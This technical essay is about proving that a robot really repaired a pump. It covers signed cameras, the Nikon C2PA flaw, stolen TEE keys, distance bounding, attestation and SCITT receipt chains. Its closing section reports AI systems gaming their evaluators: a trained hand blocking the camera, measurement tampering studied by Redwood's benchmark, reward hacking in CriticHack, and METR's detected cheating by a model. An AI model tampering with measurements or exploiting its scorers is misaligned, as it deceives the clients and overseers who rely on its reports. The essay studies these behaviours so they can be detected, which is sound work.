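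Video is much harder to protect because it contains so much data. Jang's prototype needed about ten million clock cycles to authenticate one frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is 300 million cycles a second, faster than the circuit could run on his chip. Jang concludes that video needs dedicated cryptographic hardware, which some phone processors already have. His paper is a proposal with a partial prototype, and it gives no power figures.

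### Signed cameras and the Nikon case

Some professional cameras sign pictures as they take them. They follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), under which a picture carries a signed record of its origin and later edits, called a manifest. In Canon's system, which began rolling out in May 2026, the manifest includes the date, time, location, equipment and camera settings. Canon warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. A timestamp from an outside authority can show that the picture existed by a certain time.

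The photography magazine DOCMA points out in *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* that C2PA mainly confirms that an image and its metadata belong together and come from a particular source. It doesn't prove that the image shows reality. If the repair robot photographs a large print of a dry pump, the picture still verifies, because the camera took it at the recorded time and with the recorded settings, and nobody has edited it since. The manifest is accurate even though the print may show a different pump.

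Sony sells an authenticity service whose 3D verification can tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen, according to the company's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. The 3D verification would probably catch the print, but not a staged scene or the identical pump next door. At launch the service covered only still images, so a client couldn't use it for a video of the repair.

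The signing process itself can fail, as it did on Nikon's Z6III camera. Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to the camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, a user, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign an image that included an unsigned photograph. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture.

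The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). Revocation only affects programs that check for it, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification sites continued to accept the falsified images. Nearly a year later, the service was still disabled (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon Image Space is no more*, 2026).

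Revocation also means honest users can no longer use the revoked certificates to prove that their pictures are genuine. A trusted timestamp can preserve the proof for pictures taken before a flaw appeared, but the Z6III's signing function appears to have had this flaw since its release. A client should therefore check for revocation again before relying on old evidence in a dispute, and the contract should specify who pays for a new measurement if a certificate is revoked after the job. Having at least one reading that doesn't depend on the same manufacturer also helps.

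### Stolen attestation keys

The Nikon flaw caused a camera's key to be misused. A copied key is worse, because whoever has it can sign anything without the device. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. All three required access to the machine but only fairly cheap equipment, and some recovered the keys the processors use to attest which code they run. With such a key, an attacker can produce valid evidence that a program ran inside a genuine TEE when it ran elsewhere or didn't run at all.

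Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and that customers should keep the machines physically secure. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but not for a robot whose operator keeps it overnight and could tamper with it.

These attacks targeted servers and may not work unchanged on the smaller processors in robots, but those processors don't necessarily resist physical attacks any better. A client who depends on a TEE should ask the maker whether the TEE protects against attacks by the device's owner, and should accept only the keys of the particular devices registered for the job. If the verifier accepts any genuine processor of a certain model, a key stolen from any one of them is enough to forge evidence about the pump.

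### Showing when a reading was taken

The random number in step 3 of the signing process prevents an operator from passing off a good signed recording from last month as new. Nobody could have signed a record containing that number before the client sent it. If the client sends the number at 10:00:00 and has the signed reading by 10:00:02, the reading was signed within those two seconds, even if the device's clock is wrong. The measurement was also taken within those two seconds, provided that the secure element can sign only new readings from the sensor, not stored ones.

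Many cameras can't include a random number in a signature. *C-14* (2020), a system for drone videos, instead uses a sequence of motions as the challenge. The drone has to fly this sequence while filming, and its operator couldn't have known it in advance. The movement in the video shows that it was filmed after the challenge was issued, and the posting time shows that it was filmed before it was posted. The drone could also film a screen with a signed timestamp, but this requires equipment on the ground.

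A plant has more ways to issue a physical challenge. The client could change the pump's speed slightly at a time it chooses and look for the change in the pressure and vibration readings. The change won't appear if the robot is recording a different pump or replaying an old file. A technician can also release a little test gas near the seal, which a working detector will register unless something, such as a plastic bag, is covering it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a system adds a secret signal to its own motor commands and checks whether the sensors report the expected effect.

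### Showing where a reading was taken

Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a transmitter can imitate them. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has offered free authentication since July 2025 through its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite sends an authentication code with its data and, a little later, discloses the key for checking that code. To forge the code, an attacker would need the key before the satellite disclosed it. The receiver must get the roughly correct time from another source, because otherwise an attacker could feed it old messages whose keys are already public.

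OSNMA authenticates the content of the messages, but a receiver calculates its position from their arrival times. Somebody who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay can therefore still shift the position. OSNMA also doesn't protect the position after the receiver calculates it, so the receiver should sign it. Satellite signals are weak or absent inside buildings, where many pumps are.

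Distance bounding works indoors. The client or the site owner installs a beacon near the pump, which sends the robot's secure element an unpredictable challenge by radio and times the reply. Suppose the robot is at distance $d$ and takes a time $t_p$ to process the challenge. The signal has to travel $d$ in each direction, and nothing travels faster than light, whose speed is $c$. The round-trip time $t$ is therefore at least $2d/c + t_p$, which gives

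$$d \le \frac{c\,(t - t_p)}{2}$$

If $t - t_p$ is 100 nanoseconds, the robot is at most 15 metres away. It can seem farther away by replying late, but it can't seem closer by relaying the challenge to another site, because the relay adds time.

The bound depends heavily on $t_p$. If the beacon's calculation uses 500 nanoseconds and the robot actually replies in 200, the robot can be 45 metres farther away than the bound. The calculation should therefore use the shortest processing time that any hardware could achieve. Producing a digital signature takes far too long to be part of the timed reply, so the usual protocols exchange single bits very quickly and authenticate the whole exchange afterwards. A robot could reply early by guessing a bit, but its chance of guessing 20 bits in a row correctly is about one in a million.

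One beacon shows only that the robot is somewhere within a circle. With three beacons around a work area, a robot inside the triangle they form can't pretend to be at another point inside it, because that point would be closer to at least one beacon and the robot can't fake a shorter distance. But the beacons locate the chip that holds the key, so if the operator could copy the key into a small radio and leave that radio beside the pump, the robot could be somewhere else.

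### Showing which object it was

A limit of 15 metres can't distinguish two pumps side by side. The usual solution is for the robot to photograph a serial number or printed code on the pump during the job. But anybody can copy a printed code and stick it on another pump. An electronic tag with its own key is harder to copy because it signs a fresh random number each time the robot reads it. The robot's secure element can include the tag's reply in the same signed record as the leak reading.

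The tag proves only that the tag was there. Somebody could unscrew it and move it to another pump, so removing it should destroy it. It should also be on the part being checked. A tag on the pump's casing doesn't show whether the robot fitted a new seal. To verify that, the client needs the new seal's serial number and probably the old seal as well. If the pump has an electronic controller, the controller can identify itself in the same way as a tag and is much harder to move.

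### Several sensors behind one computer

A false reading is easier to spot when other sensors measure something related. When a pump restarts, the motor draws current, the discharge pressure rises and the casing vibrates, all within a few seconds. Somebody who falsifies only the pressure reading has to make it consistent with the current and vibration readings.

Checking sensors against each other works only if nobody can change all the readings at once. Suppose three sensors each have a 1 percent chance of giving a false result, and the client goes by the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two sensors are wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose all three send their readings through the robot's main computer, which has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. The chance of a false majority rises to about 1 percent, more than 30 times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor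 to the same computer would hardly reduce it, because an attacker who controls the computer can change every reading that passes through it.

A single fault can affect several sensors at once, even without an attacker. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sensors on one robot can share a power supply, a clock and a driver library. They also share a location, so if the robot has gone to the wrong pump, its camera, microphone and gas detector will all give accurate readings of the wrong pump.

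If each sensor signs its readings with its own key, the main computer is no longer a shared cause. The sensors still share a location and power supply, so the client also needs at least one instrument that isn't on the robot and has its own power and route to the client, such as the site's pressure transmitter. For a slow leak, which hardly affects the pressure, a fixed gas detector would be better.

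## Linking signed records into an attestation chain

A single repair can leave the client with a dozen signed records, including leak readings from two detectors, evidence about the robot's software and an inspector's report. Each signature protects one record, but none shows how the records fit together or whether someone has withheld one. The client therefore needs an attestation chain, a series of linked statements that leads from the physical measurement to the decision to accept the work. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has published documents on how to appraise a device and how to log signed statements. A proposal from the summer of 2026 adds a receipt for the physical job.

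### How a verifier appraises one robot

RFC 9334, the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, divides device attestation into roles.

| Role | In the pump job | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The robot | Evidence: signed claims about its hardware, software and settings |
| Endorser | The robot's manufacturer | A signed endorsement that the robot's key sits in genuine hardware |
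| Reference value provider | The manufacturer, or the firm that wrote the repair software | Reference values, such as digests of the approved software versions |
| Verifier | An appraisal service | A signed attestation result, after comparing the evidence with its policy |
| Relying party | The client | A decision, after comparing the result with its own policy |

The robot collects the evidence in layers as it starts up. A program in read-only memory measures the bootloader by hashing it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system before running it. Because each layer measures the next, a modified operating system can't supply its own measurement.

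A repair robot usually contains several computers. The arm controller and the gas detector may each produce evidence, and the main computer collects it and forwards it with a description of the whole machine. The verifier's policy should list the parts that must supply evidence. Otherwise somebody could unplug the calibrated gas detector, and the robot might still pass on evidence from the remaining parts.

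The attestation result can be a yes or no, or it can contain details for the client to judge. With those details, a client whose contract requires version 4.3 of the repair software can reject a robot running 4.2, even if the verifier accepts it. Because the verifier signs the result, the client doesn't have to trust and keep track of every manufacturer's keys. But whoever writes the verifier's policy decides which robots pass, so the operator shouldn't write it.

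### Appraisal at a site with no signal

Many pumps are in basements or remote stations where the robot can't connect to the verifier. RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence, and the lack of a connection affects each one differently.

In the passport model, the robot sends its evidence to the verifier and carries the signed result with it. It could do this at the depot at 7:00. A terminal beside the pump that already has the verifier's public key can then check the result offline. But the result describes the robot as it was at 7:00. If a technician installs different software on the robot at 8:00, the terminal will still accept the result until it expires. A shorter validity period reduces that risk but may lock a delayed robot out of the pump room.

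In the background-check model, the robot gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. The evidence may be just seconds old, and the operator can't choose which of several results to present. However, the relying party's terminal can't get a result without a connection to the verifier.

The choice of model depends on how long the decision can wait. The decision to admit the robot to the pump room is immediate, so the passport model suits it better. Payment can usually wait until evening, so the terminal can store the robot's evidence and forward it when a connection is available. Birkholz and colleagues note that one device can use both models for different relying parties.

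When evidence arrives late, it is also harder to show when the robot produced it. A random number from the client helps only if it reaches the robot before the measurement. If the robot measures at 10:00 but receives the number after leaving the basement at 15:00, its signature can't show that the measurement was made at 10:00. The terminal beside the pump should therefore issue the number, which it can do offline.

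Another option is an epoch identifier, a value that a trusted service periodically sends to robots and verifiers. The robot puts the latest one it has in its evidence. With a new identifier every hour, evidence that contains the 10:00 identifier can't have been created before 10:00. If that evidence reaches the verifier just after 16:00, the verifier has to accept the seven most recent identifiers, or it will reject genuine evidence as stale.

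### What a transparency service adds

An operator can sign two versions of a record and show each to a different party, and both signatures will be valid. A transparency service makes this easier to detect by keeping an append-only log of signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a standard design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Its examples come from software supply chains, but the design also applies to other kinds of statements.

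The standard compares registration to notarisation. The issuer (whoever signs the statement) submits it to the service. The service checks the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, RFC 9942), also published in June 2026, defines the receipt's format. The format supports two kinds of proof based on a Merkle tree, the structure that can also tie one video frame to a whole recording.

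- An inclusion proof shows that a statement is in the log. The client checks it against a root that the service has signed. For a log of a million statements, this takes at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes, and no connection.
- A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. The service therefore can't delete or rewrite an old statement without failing this check.

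RFC 9942 also mentions proofs that something is not in a log but defines no format for them. So a client can use the RFC's formats to prove that the operator registered a successful repair, but not to prove that the operator registered nothing else about the pump.

RFC 9943 (Birkholz et al.) states that registration proves only that an issuer produced a statement, not that the statement is true. It also acknowledges that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the standard, which says SCITT makes it possible to confirm that a source has provided a complete history. The standard advises relying parties to reject statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. That stops an operator from using an unregistered success report, but the operator can still hide a failure by not registering it.

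The order of statements in the log also needn't match the order in which issuers signed them, unless the service's policy promises this. And a receipt can reveal the size of the log. If an operator kept a separate log for failed repairs, a receipt for the fortieth failure would tell that client about the other 39. (The operator might consider this a defect, though its other customers might not.)

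Services still need a common way to accept statements. Slides from July 2026 for the IETF's SCITT working group describe a draft interface in which the service either returns a receipt immediately or gives the sender an address to check later. If the service gives only an address, a robot that is about to lose its connection could leave without a receipt.

### A receipt for one job at one site

Wilder (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Physical-Site Engagement Receipts*, adapts this design to physical work. Each receipt is a signed statement about one "engagement", a limited period in which a robot, person or crew works at a site under stated rules. A TEE installed at the site seals the evidence. (Wilder's receipt describes the job, so it needs its own receipt from the transparency service. To keep them apart, the service's one is called a log receipt from here on.)

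| Part of the receipt | What it contains | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Site | An identifier, a broad class such as "industrial", and a digest of the rules on who may work there, where and when | It identifies a location, so the pump's identity has to be in the sealed evidence |
| Actor | Identifiers for the robot and its operator, and whether the actor is autonomous, semi-autonomous, a person or a crew | An identifier is only a label until somebody ties it to a company |
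| Engagement | The type of work, start and end times, an outcome such as "completed" or "aborted", whether the actor kept to the site's rules, and a digest of the evidence | It has no field for the leak rate or the acceptance condition |
| Attestation | The type of TEE, measurements of its start-up software, the digest and size of the sealed evidence, the signing key's identifier and a validity period | A verifier needn't check that the receipt's date falls within that period |
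| Write-in | Which of the site's own systems received the receipt or a reference to it, when, and a digest of that system's acknowledgement | The issuer may have written the acknowledgement itself |
| Hash chain | A sequence number, the previous receipt's digest and this receipt's own digest | It can't show whether a later receipt exists |

The write-in exists because site staff won't use a receipt that never reaches their maintenance software. It works in one direction only, so the maintenance software can't change the receipt. In the August draft, the digest didn't show whether the acknowledgement came from the site's system or from the issuer. After a reviewer pointed this out, Wilder added a field for the acknowledgement's origin in a September revision.

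The draft also doesn't explain how a receipt can contain a write-in posted after the issuer sealed it. In its example, the issuer seals the receipt at 14:00:00, but the sealed contents include a write-in posted at 14:00:05.

### Who controls what in the site receipt

Wilder's design requires three separate parties for every receipt, so that none of them can produce a valid one alone.

- The site owner controls physical access to the TEE and keeps it running. It can unplug the machine, but it can't extract the key or change what the TEE signs. The September revision defines this role by control of the hardware, whoever owns the building.
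- The chip vendor vouches, through the hardware's root of trust, that the signing key belongs to a genuine TEE.
- The issuer writes the receipt, has the TEE sign it, registers it and posts it to the site's system.

The robot's operator isn't on this list. The draft describes the operator as distinct from the issuer when a third-party witness signs, which implies that the operator can otherwise be the issuer. An operator could then write receipts for its own work without breaking the separation of roles. The September revision adds a field for whether the issuer is affiliated with the site owner, but none for whether it is affiliated with the operator. A client should therefore require an issuer that is independent of the operator.

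A smaller problem is that a client who owns the site could unplug the TEE before a successful repair and then refuse to pay because there is no receipt. The contract should cover such outages, for instance by requiring an independent inspector to measure the leak at the client's expense.

The three-party protection also depends on how the issuer signs. In what Wilder calls direct-witness mode, the TEE's own key signs the receipt. In delegated-witness mode, the issuer signs with a key that may be held outside the TEE, under a credential from the TEE. The September revision says delegated mode gives a weaker guarantee, and a verifier has to check the issuer's published manifest to see which mode applies.

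If someone later suspects that a thief has copied the TEE's key, the site owner or the issuer can declare the TEE's new receipts untrustworthy, but only the issuer can cast doubt on its earlier ones. If the operator is the issuer, the decision about those earlier receipts rests with the party that may have benefited from them.

### Where the proposal stands

A receipt under this design does not show that the work was safe, correct or effective, that conditions at the site were as recorded, or that nobody did unrecorded work outside the monitored area. Wilder forbids relying parties to infer any of this. A receipt that records the outcome as "completed" and the robot as "within" the site's rules can still be valid if the new seal leaks. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) sets a similar limit for software agents, whose receipts do not attest that any physical effect occurred.

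The proposal is an individual draft from Rob Wilder of Wilder Robotics and has no standing as a standard. The first version appeared in July 2026, and the September revision expires in March 2027. Its prototype can create receipts and, since September, check a chain of them. But it can't register receipts with a transparency service, which the draft requires. According to the draft, none of the receipts the prototype has produced so far conform. Wilder knows of no other implementation.

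The design also leaves out two situations that matter for the pump. The first is a TEE that travels inside the robot. The design covers only a TEE installed at the site, though Wilder expects to address the mobile case in a later revision. The second is a site without a connection, where no receipt can be validly issued because the issuer must be able to reach a transparency service when it issues one.

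### Recording the outcome as well

Morrow and Sogomonian point out that a healthy device may still fail to complete an action, and their draft on execution outcomes comes closer to what the client needs. Their execution receipt identifies the request, the requester and the inputs, and records the status, outputs and completion time that the robot claims. For the pump, the outputs could include the final leak reading, which Wilder's receipt leaves in the sealed evidence.

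The client would check the robot's signature and its attestation result, confirm that the receipt matches this request, and compare the claimed outcome with outside evidence. If the robot misread its detector and reported 5 parts per million while the site's own detector showed 400, only the last check would catch the error.

For sites without a connection, their draft also suggests having the robot write its receipts to a local append-only log, such as write-once storage, which somebody periodically copies to an outside auditor. The robot must be unable to alter the log, and the client must get the public key by a route the robot doesn't control. This would suit the basement pump if the site owner keeps the storage, because an operator who kept it could replace it before the auditor's next visit.

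### Three receipts and one missing

In Wilder's hash chain, each receipt includes the digest of the one before it. In simplified form, the digest of receipt $n$ is

$$h_n = H(n \,\|\, h_{n-1} \,\|\, \text{the rest of receipt } n)$$

Suppose a robot visits the plant three times. The real digests have 64 characters, shortened here to four.

| Visit | Sequence number | Previous digest | Own digest |
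|---|---|---|---|
| The robot replaces the seal | 0 | None | a41f |
| It returns to adjust the seal and damages a coolant line | 1 | a41f | 7c02 |
| It inspects the pump and finds a leak | 2 | 7c02 | e95b |

An operator that wants to hide the damaged line presents receipts 0 and 2. The client's software checks that the second receipt is number 1 and that its previous digest is a41f. Both checks fail, because the receipt is number 2 and its previous digest is 7c02. The operator can't correct either value without the issuer's key.

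If the operator wants to hide the leak instead, it presents only receipts 0 and 1. Their numbers are consecutive and receipt 1 contains the digest of receipt 0, so both checks pass. Nothing in receipt 1 can point to receipt 2, because the issuer signed receipt 1 before receipt 2 existed. Omitting receipts from the end of a chain is called truncation. The first version of Wilder's draft claimed that the chain would detect truncation, but the August version withdrew the claim.

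An issuer can remove a record from the chain because it holds the signing key. For example, it can sign the leak inspection again as number 1, with a41f as the previous digest. The new chain omits the damaged coolant line but still passes every check. The issuer has then signed two conflicting histories, which is known as equivocation.

The client can expose either trick if it kept a copy of the original receipt 2. A chain that ends at receipt 1 is then too short, and a different receipt 2 won't match the copy. Wilder therefore recommends that relying parties keep the highest-numbered receipt they have verified. If the client kept only receipt 1, though, it can't tell whether receipt 2 exists. A short chain doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest, because somebody may have saved it before the third visit.

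An audited log can help a client that kept nothing. If the issuer registered all three receipts, an auditor who goes through the log will find receipt 2, or two different receipts with number 1. An auditor can't detect this from the log receipt attached to receipt 1 alone, so somebody has to search the log. The search should also cover every service that the client accepts, since an issuer could register a different history with each. A log that the issuer runs offers less protection. Wilder permits such a log if the issuer discloses the arrangement, but relying parties may not treat it as outside evidence.

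Neither method works if the issuer never registered receipt 2 and the client never received it. The auditor then finds a consistent chain of two receipts that appears complete. Wilder's rule that issuers must register every receipt doesn't help, because a transparency service can't enforce it.

The client then needs a record from outside the chain. The plant's door log might show a third visit, or the maintenance plan might show that an inspection was due. The contract can also require the issuer to register a signed statement every Friday giving the number and digest of its latest receipt. To hide receipt 2, the issuer would have to state falsely that its latest receipt is number 1. If receipt 2 later surfaced, it would contradict that statement.

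An issuer could also get around the chain more simply, because it keeps a separate chain for each site and assigns the site identifiers itself. It could register good jobs under one identifier for the plant and bad ones under another, and both chains would pass verification. The contract should therefore specify a single identifier for the plant.

### The links that cryptography doesn't supply

Even a complete chain leaves several questions that software can't settle by checking signatures.

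| Record | What software can check | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Leak reading | The detector's key signed it | The detector was accurate enough |
| Site receipt | Its signatures, numbering and log receipt | The sealed evidence concerns this pump |
| Inspection report | The inspector's key signed it | The inspector was authorised to make this inspection |
| Any signed record | The signature matches a public key | Which company or person answers for that key |
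| Acceptance | The client's key signed the decision | The evidence meets the acceptance condition |

The calibration certificate named in the signed reading covers the detector's accuracy if the laboratory signed it and it was valid on the day of the repair.

An inspector's key can remain valid after their authority ends, so someone who leaves an inspection company on Friday may still be able to sign a report on Monday. The company may also be accredited to inspect lifts but not pumps. The verifier therefore needs the company's accreditation certificate, including its scope, and the company's confirmation that the inspector was authorised to sign on its behalf on the date of signing. The verifier should save copies of both with the report, because a public register may later show only the current status.

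The parties also have to link each key to a legal person. Wilder's draft leaves this to a separate identity manifest but specifies no format for it. A receipt might identify the operator as "operator:north-17", but a client whose pump motor is ruined needs a company it can sue, and that company may be a subsidiary with no assets. An annex to the contract should list each key with the legal name and registration number of the company responsible for it. RFC 9943 requires issuers to change their keys regularly, so the parties have to keep the annex up to date and retain old entries for as long as a warranty claim is possible.

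The client, or someone authorized to act for it, should sign the acceptance decision as a separate statement. The statement should identify the acceptance condition, the evidence, the decision rule and the person or program that decided. A program can decide when the condition is purely numerical, such as a leak below 10 parts per million for an hour. The program shouldn't treat "completed" in a site receipt as a decision, because the issuer wrote it and the receipt contains no acceptance condition.

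If the client accepts the repair on Monday and learns on Thursday that the gas detector was faulty, it can register a new statement that supersedes the acceptance. The acceptance itself stays in the log, which is append-only, so the payer's software has to look for a superseding statement before it releases the money.

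## Keeping the worker from shaping its own evidence

Signing a frame doesn't help if the worker controls what the camera sees. A repair robot's camera may sign each frame at capture while the robot's arm hides the seal in all of them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation when they trained programs by having people compare pairs of short clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

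The robot didn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns approval, and the judges approved when the robot's hand was in the right line of sight. A repair robot could learn misleading behaviour in the same way if its operator retrains it on the jobs that clients accepted.

### Measurement tampering and latent knowledge

Measurement tampering means making measurements show a good outcome without achieving it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an AI system that subverts several measurements of the same outcome. The simulated hand is a borderline case, because it only had to look right from one camera. At the plant, tampering in this sense would mean making the gas detector, the pressure record and the camera all show a good repair while the seal leaked.

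A system that tampers successfully has information its overseer lacks, namely that the measurements are false. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge", after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. In the standard example, a model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. To do this, it probably has to work out whether the diamond is still there, and the aim is to extract that intermediate answer. Likewise, a model that accurately predicts the gas detector's reading would have to account for both the seal and anything covering the detector.

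Roger and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suspect that tampering is easier to detect than most hidden knowledge. A failed attempt can leave evidence, such as two cameras that disagree. Even when the measurements agree, they do so for different reasons, because a real diamond makes them all positive at once, while a tamperer has to produce the agreement artificially. They call this view quite speculative.

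### The Redwood benchmark

To test detection methods, Roger and colleagues built four datasets of text examples, each with several yes-or-no measurements of whether an outcome happened. Each dataset has a trusted set, whose examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and an untrusted set. In some untrusted examples, called fake positives, every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't happen. The methods have to distinguish these from real positives without the true answers for any untrusted example.

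| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a "diamond" is still in a list after a short program has run | Three printed properties of the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story earns its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | Three methods beat the baselines |
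| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text shows each of three properties | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | The results of the program's test cases | No method beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

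Probing for evidence of tampering did best on most datasets. This method starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. The researchers then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. They hope the probe will also recognise successful tampering, in which the measurements all agree. Another method, the dirtiness probe, learns how untrusted positives differ from trusted ones, on the theory that fake positives look more unusual than real ones.

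The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.50. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89, but a version without one of its main components scored 0.90, so the method probably doesn't work for the reason its designers expected. Roger and colleagues write in one place that the best methods almost match the ceiling on the diamond and story datasets, but in another that none comes close.

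A probe with a score of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. With a threshold meant to let through 5 percent of the fake positives, the best probe let through 3.8 percent. If the scores of real and fake positives followed normal distributions of equal width, that threshold would also flag about 38 percent of the real ones, so a client with 100 sound repairs would have to investigate about 38 of them.

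The benchmark also made the task easier than it would be in a plant, because no system was trying to avoid detection. The best method failed on a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something rather than whether tampering took place. The approach can't tell a robot that interferes with a detector from one that protects it against someone else's interference. It also requires access to a model's internal state, which the operator or manufacturer may have but the client normally doesn't.

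### Later work and a test on a real robot

Research on detecting unusual behaviour inside models has continued, but mostly on other problems. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors did well on some tasks but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods could be useful in low-stakes settings. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.98 for detecting backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted to respond to a trigger, so the result may not carry over to tampering that emerges from training. Both papers study models that process text or images, and neither shows that the methods would work on a pump's sensors.

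Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant evidence from a physical robot in *CriticHack*. They trained a robot-control program in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A separate model, Robometer, scored each attempt from camera frames, and training favoured attempts with high scores. The program got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the upper one far more often. They then ran the trained programs on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table below.

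| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer | Wrong drawer as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 10.8% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| On Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% | 29.3% |
| On the simulator's record of the true result | 20.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The wrong-drawer rates for the two kinds of training differ by 14.2 percentage points, but the sample is small, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 25. The simulations show the same pattern with more data, and a second scoring model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect.

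Luo and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard result about training that keeps a program close to its starting behaviour. In simplified form, if outcome $k$ has share $q_k$ before training and receives score $r_k$, its share afterwards is

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the program closer to where it started. Suppose 17 percent of attempts succeed, 14 percent open the wrong drawer and 69 percent achieve little. If the judge's scores double the weight of both the first two outcomes relative to the third, their shares rise to about 26 and 21 percent. If the judge doubles only the weight of real successes, these rise to 29 percent and wrong-drawer attempts fall to 12 percent. The training has no preference for the wrong drawer. It reinforces any outcome that scores better than the attempts it replaces.

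The usual safeguards would have missed this, because success was rising and Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer attempts only 54 percent of the time. In a related set of simulated runs, its published success threshold passed 89 percent of the wrong-drawer attempts but only 73 percent of the true successes.

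A judge with such flaws can still be useful for training. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that training on that model's scores raised a real robot's success rate from 5 to 50 percent on one task and from 10 to 80 percent on another, over 20 trials each. A client should also ask whether the remaining failures have become harder to spot.

Luo and colleagues fixed this for their own tasks by scoring each attempt on redrawn frames, in which every object that the instruction didn't name was back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, and the real arm went for the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts. This method is practical in a simulator, but a client can't use it on a real plant. The client can still make sure that the judge identifies the right pump before assessing the repair.

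*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how judges of this kind give contradictory scores to the same robot run when somebody paraphrases the instruction. The client should therefore fix the instruction's wording in the contract, so that the operator can't try several versions and submit the one that scores best.

### Software agents that exploit their scorers

Agents that write software provide stronger evidence that capable systems exploit the way people score them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows as cheating, and it detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol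 than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

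These were software tasks, so they don't show how often a repair robot would interfere with a gas detector. A software agent can look for weaknesses in its test environment quickly and easily, whereas a robot has to move physical objects. But robots increasingly use general-purpose models for planning, and their records pass through ordinary computers. METR's findings are directly relevant if the planning software can write to the folder where the verifier looks for readings.

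METR discarded the cheating attempts and was left without data for several of its most informative long tasks. A client who excluded every job in which the robot blocked a detector would have a similar gap, so a blocked detector should count as "not shown", like any other missing reading.

### Taking the evidence out of the worker's control

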